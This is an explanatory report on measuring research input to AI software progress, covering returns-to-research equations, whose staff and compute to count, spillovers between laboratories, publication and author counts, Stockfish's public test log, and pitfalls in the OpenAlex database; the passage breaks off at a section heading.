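# Measuring research input to AI software progress

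## Research input and its place in estimates of returns

AI software progress means getting the same performance from an AI system with less computation, through better methods and data rather than more or faster chips. If last year's methods needed three units of computation to train a model of a certain ability and this year's need one, then algorithmic efficiency, written A, has tripled. Examples of such progress include the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and better filtering of training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho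 gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, compared with an older figure of threefold.

A rate of progress doesn't show how much research effort produced it. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If the same hundred researchers achieve this each year, good ideas are not getting harder to find. If the workforce also has to triple every year, each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much labor as the last, and progress will slow once the workforce stops growing. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development look more like the second case, having needed more and more researchers to sustain the same pace. Finding out which case AI software resembles requires measuring its research input.

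### The law of motion

Most of this literature rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, including data on software. Write R for research input, the combined quantity of people, computation and AI work that goes into improving algorithms in a given period. The equation is then

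(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. On the right, λ determines how much extra research effort raises that rate at a given moment. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 and rises by about 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists call the shortfall when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes", because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.

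The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency, A, rises. If research input stays the same, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves. The constant θ sets the overall speed of progress but does not affect whether it accelerates or fades.

Notation varies between papers, and the two definitions of r are easy to confuse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines r as 1 + λ − β, while most other papers define it as λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ otherwise. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 2. From here on, r means λ/β.

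### Research input as the denominator

Nobody observes λ or β directly. Their ratio, though, follows from two growth rates if progress has been steady. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives

ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln R

Now differentiate with respect to time. The constant drops out, ln A changes at the rate g_A, and ln R changes at the rate g_R:

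d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

Steady growth means that g_A is constant, so the left side is zero. The two terms on the right must then be equal, and

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This is the returns to research effort: the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research input. (On a steady path the running total of past research grows as fast as the yearly amount, so the yearly growth rate will do; on other paths the total has to be built up explicitly.)

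The growth rates here are logarithmic, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which something multiplies in a year. Doubling each year is 0.69 and tripling is 1.10. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r = 1.10/0.69 = 1.6. If input also triples, r = 1.0. With ordinary percentages, r would depend on the period measured. In the first example, it would be 200%/100% = 2.0 over one year but 800%/300% = 2.7 over two.

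So overestimating input growth lowers r and makes research look less productive than it is, while underestimating it does the reverse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides by input growth of 0.86 a year, a 2.4-fold annual increase. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI progress becomes self-accelerating, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variance in the outcome and uncertainty about input growth for only 11%. The 11% may understate the uncertainty about input, because the 0.86 comes from staff counts and the range around it, 0.64 to 1.15, covers the growth of research labor but not doubt about whether staff are the right thing to count.

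The identity also underestimates λ/β when efficiency growth is speeding up, because the left side of the differentiated equation is then positive. A hiring boom can have this effect, since input growth jumps at once and efficiency growth follows later. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing g_A by g_R works well when input keeps rising and λ is fairly large, but can mislead when λ is small. They recommend it for rough estimates. The method remains common because estimating λ and β separately takes at least four dated measurements of A, and in most areas of AI software researchers have only an average growth rate.

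The value r = 1 matters if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research input is then the amount of AI labor those chips can run, which is proportional to efficiency: R = c · A, where c is the stock of computation, as in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Substituting this into the law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with invented numbers. One AI worker writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The chips can then run two workers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress accelerates.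 This assumes that thinking is the only scarce input. If researchers must also test their ideas in experiments, and the chips for those experiments stay fixed, extra AI workers may add little, and r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, could not settle how serious this bottleneck is, because their answer reversed depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

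### What belongs in the count

The obvious input is the researchers and engineers who propose changes, write the code and interpret the results. Computation, or compute, is harder to classify because laboratories use it for several purposes, only some of which are research.

| Use of compute | What the laboratory gets | Part of research input? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | The weights of a released model | No |
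| Experiment compute | Results from trial runs, unreleased models and ablations (tests that remove one component to see what it contributed) | Yes |
| Research inference compute | Work by AI models on the laboratory's own research | Yes |
| Serving customers | Answers for outside users | No |

The word "compute" on its own causes confusion because its meaning varies between papers. In Tadepalli's model it means the computation that runs automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu's "research compute" is closer to experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for training compute, experiment compute and research inference compute, and combine only the last two with human labor to form R.

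Leaving out final training runs makes sense because they apply methods that researchers have already found. But it carries a risk, because some methods save more computation the larger the model. Ho's review for Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory that only builds bigger models with such a method will show rising efficiency without any new discovery, and the ratio g_A/g_R will count the gain as a result of research. Ho thinks existing estimates of r may be far too high for this reason, although he also thinks many of them use too low a figure for efficiency growth.

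Data work is the research input most easily missed in a count. Ho suggests that most software progress may come from better data, through filtering, synthetic text, and practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Laboratories buy much of this from outside firms such as Surge AI, which has had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an ingredient of AI capability, outside R, and found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it. Better data raises measured efficiency, but a count of laboratory staff and chips leaves out the people who produced it.

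### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Published figures rarely match these categories, so analysts use stand-ins such as total headcount. A stand-in can be far from the true level and still give the right growth rate. Suppose researchers make up half of a laboratory's staff every year. If headcount grows from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of researchers grows from 500 to 1,000. Headcount is always twice the number of researchers, but both have doubled.

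Now suppose headcount goes from 1,000 to 3,000 while the research share falls from 60% to 40%. Headcount has tripled, but researchers have gone from 600 to 1,200 and have only doubled. If efficiency tripled over the same period, headcount gives r = 1.0 and the actual research staff gives 1.6. In general,

measured growth = true growth + growth of the error factor

and a constant factor adds nothing. In this example the error adds 0.41 in total. Spread over ten years that would be 0.04 a year, which hardly matters. Over one or two years it can decide the result, and the fast growth of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, is recent enough that many series are short.

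Whitfill and Wu rely on two assumptions about this distinction. Their headcounts combine research and operations staff, which they note does not bias their results as long as the ratio between the two stays constant. For compute, they had a single press report on how OpenAI split its spending between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to four companies and every year back to 2014. They warn that one of their two estimates could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. The second assumption looks much weaker, because it applies one observation to a decade in which the companies changed enormously.

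Omitting a group can also create drift, even if the group never changes in size. Suppose a laboratory grows from 500 researchers to 1,500 and draws throughout on the published work of 500 academics. Its own headcount triples, but the total including the academics only doubles. Omitting AI labor is a more pressing problem. It did little harm while AI agents did little research, but Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They still set input growth at a tripling per year, because this inference probably remains a small part of research spending and their efficiency figure dates from 2024. That choice is reasonable for past data but will become less so with each year of new data.

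### The order of decisions

It would be convenient to try several input series and keep the one that best explains the record of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues found that this often fails. In many of the cases they consider, no input series fits significantly better than λ = 0, a law in which research effort has no effect at all. The measurer has to choose on other grounds, and the choices come in roughly this order:

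1. Whose work counts. Narrow groups often grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, expect that adding academia to a count of laboratories would slow measured input growth and so raise r.
2. What unit to use for human work: papers, authors, staff, or staff weighted by pay.
3. How much compute went to experiments, once final training runs and customer use are out of the figure.
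4. How to count research by AI agents, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public spending data.
5. How to combine the parts, usually by weighting each one's growth by its share of spending. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report information of this kind, since estimates of r depend on how spending divides among people, experiments and AI labor.
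6. Whether the yearly growth rate is enough, or whether growth has been so uneven that past input has to be added up into a stock, with an assumption about the research done before the data begin.

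## Deciding whose work counts

Many people help to reduce the computation that an AI model needs. The smallest group is the researchers who design a laboratory's training methods. A broader count could add the engineers who run the chips and prepare the data, the rest of the company, its competitors, universities and open-source developers, and the outside firms that supply training data. The input should include only the people who produced the efficiency gains under study.

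### From the research team outward

The narrowest option is to count only the researchers who work on pretraining and post-training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine its behavior with examples, feedback and practice tasks. Improving methods is these researchers' main job, so the count includes little besides research. But it leaves out many other people who make training more efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sixteen of these either make each training step more efficient or spread the work over many chips, which is largely a job for infrastructure engineers.

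Whether to add those engineers depends on the unit used to measure efficiency. Thirteen of the techniques give mathematically the same result as the methods they replaced. FlashAttention, for example, moves less data to and from the chip's memory during a central step of the Transformer. That saves time and money but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations, which is what most estimates of A count. In those estimates, the engineers' work raises A only indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. An estimate in dollars or chip-hours would include the saving directly. The case for counting data engineers is stronger under either unit, because better training text lowers the number of operations needed.

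Counting everyone at one laboratory is practical because total headcount is often the only staff figure outsiders can get, but it includes sales and office staff, whose share of the workforce may change. Counting staff at all the frontier laboratories accounts for ideas that pass between them, but requires deciding which companies were at the frontier each year. Universities and open-source developers also supply ideas that the companies use. Much of what they publish is unrelated to language models, however, and Ho and Whitfill could not establish how much computation academics have had over time.

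Data contractors are the hardest group to place. Ho's review for Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, but much of what contractors sell is finished data. Working out a better way to generate programming exercises is research, while producing ten thousand more exercises by the same method is closer to supplying raw material. Cunningham and colleagues suggest building partial estimates of data spending from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, but the total would not separate research from production. None of the contractors' work counts in a study that compares models trained on the same data, but some of it does if the study's efficiency figure includes gains from better data, as most do.

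### Matching the count to the gains

Efficiency can mean what one company can achieve with its own methods or what the field can achieve with methods open to everyone, and each meaning requires a different count of research input. A company's private gains come from its own staff and what they learn from outside. The field's gains come from everyone whose methods become public, including universities and rival companies.

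Mixing the two can produce large errors. Suppose a new company starts with methods that need nine times as much computation as the best public ones. Over the next year, public methods become three times as efficient, and the company catches up. Its own efficiency has risen 27-fold, a log growth of 3.3, compared with 1.1 for the field. Dividing 3.3 by the growth of the company's own staff would credit those staff with years of other people's discoveries.

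Published estimates seldom measure inputs and progress for exactly the same developers. Analysts usually infer efficiency growth from the public models of many developers. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho says that one of his own papers assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. He now calls this assumption clearly false, and reports Whitfill's argument that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho and Whitfill then compared a field-wide trend of 1.1 a year with the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI alone. That comparison is safe only if OpenAI's inputs grew as fast as all the inputs behind the trend, which is unlikely if slower-growing groups contributed much to it.

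The staff count and the measured progress also have to cover the same stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from a study of pretraining, but their staff figures include people who work on post-training and everything else. If laboratories have been adding post-training staff faster than pretraining staff, total headcount overstates the growth in pretraining effort.

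### Tracing techniques to their origins

Economists call it a "spillover" when one group benefits from another group's research. Ho and Whitfill's example is the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a network layer's input to its output so information can pass through many layers without fading. Microsoft researchers introduced it in 2015 for image recognition. The Transformer uses these shortcuts throughout, so today's language models depend on work that a count of language researchers leaves out. Adding every computer-vision paper would include that work, but it would also add much work that never affected language models.

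Six techniques from Barnett's catalogue show how varied the origins are.

| Technique | Purpose | Where it began | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits words into reusable fragments | University of Edinburgh, 2015 | Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | Google, 2017 | Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| AdamW | Sets how training adjusts the model's weights | University of Freiburg, 2017 | Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 |
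| FlashAttention | Reduces memory traffic | Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, 2022 | Llama 3 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against the amount of training text | DeepMind, 2022 | Llama 3 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Shrinks the memory needed to generate text | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |

Universities are better represented here than in the whole catalogue, where they account for seven of the 36 techniques and companies for the other 29. However, only five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and he thinks even five may be an overcount, because developers tend to cite their own work. One of the others, a way of dividing tasks among groups of threads on a graphics chip, dates from a 2014 paper on programming languages, so even a count of every AI researcher in the world would miss the work behind it.

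Tracing ideas in this way takes a lot of judgment. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) looked for the earliest paper behind each innovation in the ten largest publicly documented language models of the time. Of the 26 innovations they list with a company affiliation, 14 came from Google (excluding DeepMind), five from OpenAI and three from Meta. They left out purely academic work such as Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, so their list can't show how much universities contributed. They also credit a company with any paper that has at least one company author. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, is therefore credited to Google, though two of its three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third worked at both Toronto and Google.

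The origins of some techniques are disputed or lost. Cottier and colleagues found three candidate sources in the language-model literature for one way of placing normalization inside the Transformer, and one of those sources cited a computer-vision paper. They chose the earliest use in a Transformer. They dropped weight decay, a standard method for keeping a model's weights small, because its history may go back to ridge regression, a statistical technique much older than modern AI.

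### How much weight outside work deserves

The argument for counting only laboratories is that an idea has little value until someone shows that it works in a very large model. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Ho quotes in the review for Epoch AI. Outsiders usually lack the chips to test ideas at large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of computing power.

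Barnett's figures support this argument only in part. About half of the catalogued techniques could have been developed on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip, which many university groups could afford. But he counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later testing at scale. The hardware needed to develop new techniques has also grown by a factor of 2.14 a year, and on that trend the median technique in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. So universities have been able to develop new ideas at low cost, while companies have paid to find out which ones hold up at scale, but the share of new techniques that universities can afford to develop may be shrinking.

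The case for a wider count is that companies use techniques developed elsewhere, and Epoch AI notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. Small experiments can also be useful. Chan and colleagues cite successful extrapolations from very small scales, although they leave open how far the method can go. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of AI publications, describes universities as concentrating on algorithms, efficiency and theory, and companies on large-scale deployment. A should reflect work on efficiency, though a survey of topics can't show whether anyone used the results.

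A laboratory-only count gives the right growth rate if outside research contributes almost nothing or grows as fast as research inside the laboratories. The first condition seems to conflict with the traced techniques. The second also looks doubtful, since Ho and Whitfill point to a rising private share of chip clusters and a falling academic share of notable models.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many useful ideas come from inside. Let w be the laboratories' share. If laboratory staff grow at 0.85 a year, which is Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, and outside researchers grow at an assumed 0.10, then

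growth of relevant input = w · 0.85 + (1 − w) · 0.10

If each group supplies half the useful ideas (w = 0.5), the logarithmic growth rate of relevant input is about 0.48 a year. Relevant input then grows 1.6-fold a year, while laboratory staff grow 2.3-fold. The logarithmic rate is 0.70 at w = 0.8 and 0.25 at w = 0.2.

Nobody knows the value of w. Companies produced 29 of the 36 catalogued techniques, which would put w near 0.8 for all companies together, but this count treats byte-pair encoding and the Transformer as equally important. In the LSTM experiments that Ho reviews for Epoch AI, most of the efficiency gain came from two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. Both began in companies, so weighting techniques by the computation they saved would raise w. Counting secret techniques at closed laboratories would raise it further, since the catalogue contains only what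 open developers disclosed. However, the catalogue does not count the earlier work that a technique builds on, such as the residual connections that the Transformer took from elsewhere.

The share may also change over time. A fixed w is appropriate if laboratories and outsiders supply different kinds of ideas and each depends on the other. If their ideas can replace one another, the faster-growing group will come to supply most of the input. Starting from one half, the laboratories' share would reach 68% after one year and about 90% after three, by which time relevant input would be growing at 0.78. Barnett's catalogue offers weak evidence of such a shift. Universities produced four of the ten techniques from 2019 or earlier, but only three of the 26 later ones. These numbers are small, and five of the later techniques are DeepSeek's own, which DeepSeek was especially likely to cite.

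Laboratories, at least, could gather better evidence. Barnett proposes weighting each technique by the computation it saves, instead of simply counting techniques. A laboratory could also retrain a small model without the outside techniques it had adopted over the past two years and measure how much more computation the model needed. Going back further makes little sense, because removing the Transformer would leave no working model to test. Internal records would also help. If staff test 200 published ideas and keep four, the records would show both how much the company gained from outside and how much of its own effort went into selecting ideas.

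### Ideas that pass between companies

Companies also learn from one another. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Competitors who know that a method works can direct their effort toward it, even if they know few details. Researchers also gossip and change jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which drew many of its people from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories.

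Counting research separately for each company can mislead because discoveries spread between companies. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's headcount falls by one and Anthropic's rises by one, but OpenAI still knows what the researcher discovered there, and Anthropic may now know it too. Leaked documents have a similar effect without any change in staff. In both cases, the receiving company becomes more efficient than its own research would explain. Copying isn't free, however, and companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

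Whitfill and Wu treat each company separately, with its own efficiency level, staff and compute, and their equation has no term for what a company learns from others. They allow for fixed differences in productivity between companies, but not for changes in how much a company borrows. This matters less for their question of how easily compute can replace labor, but anyone who used the same setup to estimate r would credit a company's staff with gains that came from other companies' work.

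A compromise is to add a fraction s of everyone else's research to a company's own:

relevant input = own research + s · research at other companies

Suppose a company grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 while its competitors together grow from 4,000 to 6,000, and s is the share of competitors' research that spills over to the company. If s = 0, relevant input grows by 0.69 log units. If s = 0.5, it grows from 3,000 to 5,000, or by 0.51, and if s = 1, it grows by 0.47. Most of the change comes from the first half of the range, so even moderate spillovers make a fast-growing company's own headcount a poor guide to growth in relevant input. Evidence on s is thin. Epoch AI cites a finding from innovation economics that when companies with similar technology raise their research by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. This finding can't supply a number for s because it measures market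 value rather than algorithmic efficiency, but it suggests that s is above zero.

For the field's public efficiency, summing research input across companies makes more sense. The sum will include duplicated work, such as three laboratories separately discovering the same trick, but that work is still research effort, and the standard model already accounts for the waste with a λ below 1. Duplication distorts measured growth only if it becomes more or less common, for instance because companies start keeping more of their methods secret.

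Summing across companies also raises the problem of which ones to include. Whitfill and Wu's data begin in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Adding the four would show a jump whenever a company entered the data, even if its staff had been doing the same work elsewhere the year before. Choosing today's leaders and following them backward also favors companies that grew quickly, because it leaves out those that shrank or closed. A better series would include every company that was near the frontier at any point in the period and keep following those that fell behind.

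Distillation, which now loosely means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires a correction to the efficiency figure instead. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's review for Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so a company that distills a competitor's model appears to have made a large gain in efficiency. Adding the competitor's researchers to the input would not correct this, because the teacher's training compute would still be missing. Analysts can either leave distilled models out of the efficiency series or add a share of the teacher's training compute to theirs. Both options require knowing which models are distilled, and companies don't always disclose this. Epoch AI mentions Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had trained on Claude's outputs.

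## Counting papers, authors and test runs

Publication records are the easiest way to measure research effort across a whole field. Papers list dates, names and usually employers, and the records go back decades, whereas no payroll covers everyone who works in a field such as computer vision. Several estimates of r for AI software use counts of papers or their authors. Computer chess has a better source, a public log of the experiments behind one program.

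### From a database to a growth rate

A publication count takes six steps.

1. Choose a bibliographic database and note the date of the copy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and so did Ho and Whitfill. The catalogue's maintainers revise old records as well as adding new ones, so the same query can return different numbers a year later.
2. Define the field by subject codes. Ho and Whitfill's language-model series consists of works that carry both the code for natural language processing (C204321447) and the code for deep learning (C108583219), the use of neural networks with many layers. Requiring both leaves out language research that uses other methods. Reading a random sample of the results by hand shows how many don't belong.
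3. Keep only documents that represent research. OpenAlex's *Topics* recommends filtering to publication types such as articles, reviews and book chapters, because datasets and specimen records also receive subjects. A machine-learning count needs preprints too, meaning papers that their authors post online before or instead of formal publication.
4. Remove duplicates. One piece of work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Matching identifiers, titles and authors finds most repeats, and keeping the earliest date places the paper closest to the research.
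5. Count the papers in each year, or the different people named on them. Someone with five papers in a year counts as one author for that year.
6. Fit a growth rate over the same years as the efficiency data. The slope of a straight line through the logarithms of the yearly counts is the log growth rate. Counts of 100, 150, 240 and 380 in successive years give 0.45, or growth of 1.56-fold a year.

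### Authors in one study, papers in the other

Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors in four fields. Two of them are older than modern AI. These are SAT solving, which determines whether a logical formula can be made true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. Erdil and colleagues don't report the growth in authors, but it can be calculated from each field's efficiency growth and the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, which they do report. Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, a log rate of 0.924 a year, and the ratio was 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown at a log rate of 0.924/1.45 = 0.64 a year.

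| Field | OpenAlex codes | Period | Implied log growth in authors per year | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computer vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 0.64 | About 580-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.46 | About 6-fold |
| SAT solving | Boolean satisfiability problem | 1997–2018 | 0.08 | About 6-fold |
| Linear programming | Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.07 | About 4-fold |

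The 580-fold increase in computer vision may overstate the growth in research input. Deep learning was new to the field in 2012, so the count started very low. Researchers who had spent ten years on other vision methods were added to the count when they published their first deep-learning paper, even if they worked no more hours than before. Some of the growth therefore comes from researchers switching methods. Counting them this way may be acceptable if their older work did nothing for the efficiency of neural networks, but it makes the series hard to compare with the one for reinforcement learning, which has no second code.

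Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors, for computer vision and for language models, because some researchers are more productive than others. An author count gives a scientist who leads eight projects in a year the same weight as a student who helps with one. They describe their approach as that of earlier work, but it changes the unit from authors to papers. They published the fitted returns, with central estimates above 1, but not the growth rate of the paper counts.

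Counting authors better captures the effort of people who produce few papers, such as a researcher who spends the whole year on one difficult project. A more basic objection to counting papers is that they are a product of research. If ideas get harder to find and each publishable result takes more work, the number of papers will grow more slowly than research effort, and the estimated r will be too high. Erdil and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in patents, which economists have used to measure both research input and research output.

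A simple identity connects the two counts, since each side gives the total number of names on all the papers:

papers × authors per paper = unique authors × papers per author

In growth rates, this becomes

growth of authors = growth of papers + growth of authors per paper − growth of papers per author

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers with four authors each, and each author appears on two papers. The field then has 2,000 unique authors. A few years later it publishes 1,500 papers with five authors each, and each author still appears on two, so it has 3,750 unique authors. Papers have grown by 0.41 log units and authors by 0.63. Anyone who publishes a count should report the number of papers, authors per paper, papers per author and unique authors, because the difference between growth in papers and growth in authors often reveals the source of an error.

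### Scoring the team behind each paper

Neither count is a good measure of the quality of the people. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure it for the teams behind individual computer-vision models. Their data cover 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that classify images or locate objects in them. They worked out each model's computation from its paper. For labor, they matched machine-learning preprint authors to Scopus, a citation database. They found 90.1% of these authors there, and 96% of the 300 matches they checked were correct.

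They then trained a neural network on 49,251 publications. For each one, the network took in the authors' past papers and citations, and information such as their institutions' funding and rankings. It compressed these into one number, then used that number to predict how often others would cite the publication and how prestigious its journal would be. On 4,081 papers held back from training, the number explained more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as past publications. The number was also predictive for teams of junior researchers, for whom most of those measures predicted almost nothing.

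The score has no natural unit, however. A team that scores 6 doesn't necessarily supply twice the research labor of a team that scores 3, so a rising score can't be turned into a growth rate for R. It is better suited to comparing teams in the same year, which is how Besiroglu and colleagues used it. The score also relies on citations and journal rankings, which are imperfect measures of scientific merit.

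### Stockfish and its public test log

Erdil and colleagues measured research input to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's public testing system. Epoch AI gives the resulting estimate of returns more weight than the four estimates based on author counts, because the data are better.

A test begins when a developer submits a patch, a small change to the program. Volunteers' computers download the current version and the patched one, play the two against each other and send back the results, according to Stockfish's documentation. A central server manages the queue and calculates the statistics. Games continue until the evidence passes a set threshold. A patch that passes a test with fast games usually goes on to a second test with slower games.

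A count of test runs measures research effort more closely than a count of papers, mainly because it includes failures. A developer who tries ten ideas and finds one that works generates at least ten tests, but might write one paper or none. Tests are also dated close to when the work was done, while a paper may appear many months later. And because the tests are of changes to Stockfish, the program whose efficiency is used to measure output, it is much clearer whose work to count.

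Tests per day, averaged over 30 days, grew by 23% a year. The study could compare them with 255 dated measurements of efficiency, but for each of the other four fields it had only an average growth rate. This is also one of the few cases where the data give some support to the chosen input. A model in which tests affect progress fitted significantly better than one in which they have no effect (p ≈ 0.004), and it predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better.

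The number of Stockfish tests didn't rise in lockstep with efficiency, which makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. In US productivity data, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so about 67 yearly observations contain only as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. However, progress in Stockfish may also affect the number of tests, since developers may submit more patches when progress looks promising. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

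Tests vary greatly in size. A neural network that joined Stockfish in May 2026 passed its first test after 32,000 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) reports that a change to the search for checkmate took 203,424 games in one test and 253,488 in another. To pass, the network had to make Stockfish stronger, while the checkmate change had to avoid making it weaker. A count of tests gives each the same weight, so if the average test has become longer over the years, 23% understates the growth in testing. Multiplying games by the computing time per game would fix this, but the result would measure only computation.

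The number of tests per day reflects computation as well as human work. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 16, its tests ran on tens of thousands of processor cores. If volunteers donate more machines, tests per day can rise without any more developers.

The log leaves out some work. The training data for version 19 included hundreds of billions of chess positions that Stockfish's developers had rescored with a network from Leela, another chess engine. The test count doesn't include the research behind Leela or the work of the programmers who maintain Fishtest. Even so, the log is a better record than any public one for language models. An AI laboratory's equivalent would be a log of every training experiment, with its size and purpose.

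### When the database changes

Both publication studies used subject codes that OpenAlex calls concepts. These codes can't be used to extend the series because they are now frozen and new works don't receive them, according to OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)*. If the old query is rerun, the field will appear to collapse in the most recent years.

The replacement is a set of 4,516 topics. In October 2026 OpenAlex introduced a new classifier and reassigned works among these topics. On a random sample, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the old one. That comparison is biased toward the new classifier, because the judges worked from the title and abstract, while the old classifier also relied on citations. In a fairer check against the categories that authors choose for their own preprints, agreement on the broad field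 rose from 75% to 83%.

When OpenAlex changes its topic classifier, a narrow topic can gain or lose many papers overnight. An analyst who joins old and new assignments will see a sudden step in the topic's count, with no matching change in the total number of publications. Recounting every year under one classifier avoids this. For reproducing earlier work, OpenAlex offers a file of the old topics as they stood on 5 October 2026. A pair of concepts such as natural language processing and deep learning can't be translated exactly into topics, because a work could have any number of concepts but has at most three topics.

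Delays cause a different error. Papers are published months after the research is done, and the database may take months more to classify them. If the count falls in the latest year but the fall disappears when someone repeats the query later, that is a sign of this error. In the four-year example above, missing 30% of the final year's papers cuts the fitted growth rate from 0.45 to 0.34.

Gaps can be much larger than that. Replying to Augustyn (2026) in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, Christos Petrou described a gap that began in October 2025 and ended by January. He thought more than 80% of works were missing their topics at the peak in November. OpenAlex later reported in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works. About 10% of works still have no topic. Counting works without topics month by month is a quick way to find a gap,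 and leaving out the last year or two of data is usually safer than trying to correct it.

The catalogue also grew abruptly. OpenAlex's *walden rewrite launch* (2025) announced a rebuilt system, Walden, with 190 million additional works, including datasets and software. An unfiltered count would show a false jump in research output. Counting only journal articles removes most of the problem. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the number of articles from 2018 to 2024 before and after the change and found only slight differences. But this filter depends on labels that have also changed. OpenAlex found that "article" had become the default label for items of uncertain type, and has since drawn up a new scheme of 25 types.

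Author counts are even more fragile. Summers (2025), in *Walden authorships*, describes a paper whose author list shrank from 601 names to 100 in the new system. Altena (2025), in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors*, reported that the rewrite had brought back obsolete author identifiers. The count is too high when one person has two identifiers and too low when two people with the same name share one. OpenAlex's plans for 2026 included a complete rewrite of the software that tells authors apart, so past author counts may change again. An abrupt jump in unique authors suggests a fault in the identifiers if the numbers of papers and authors per paper hold steady.

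### When publishing habits change

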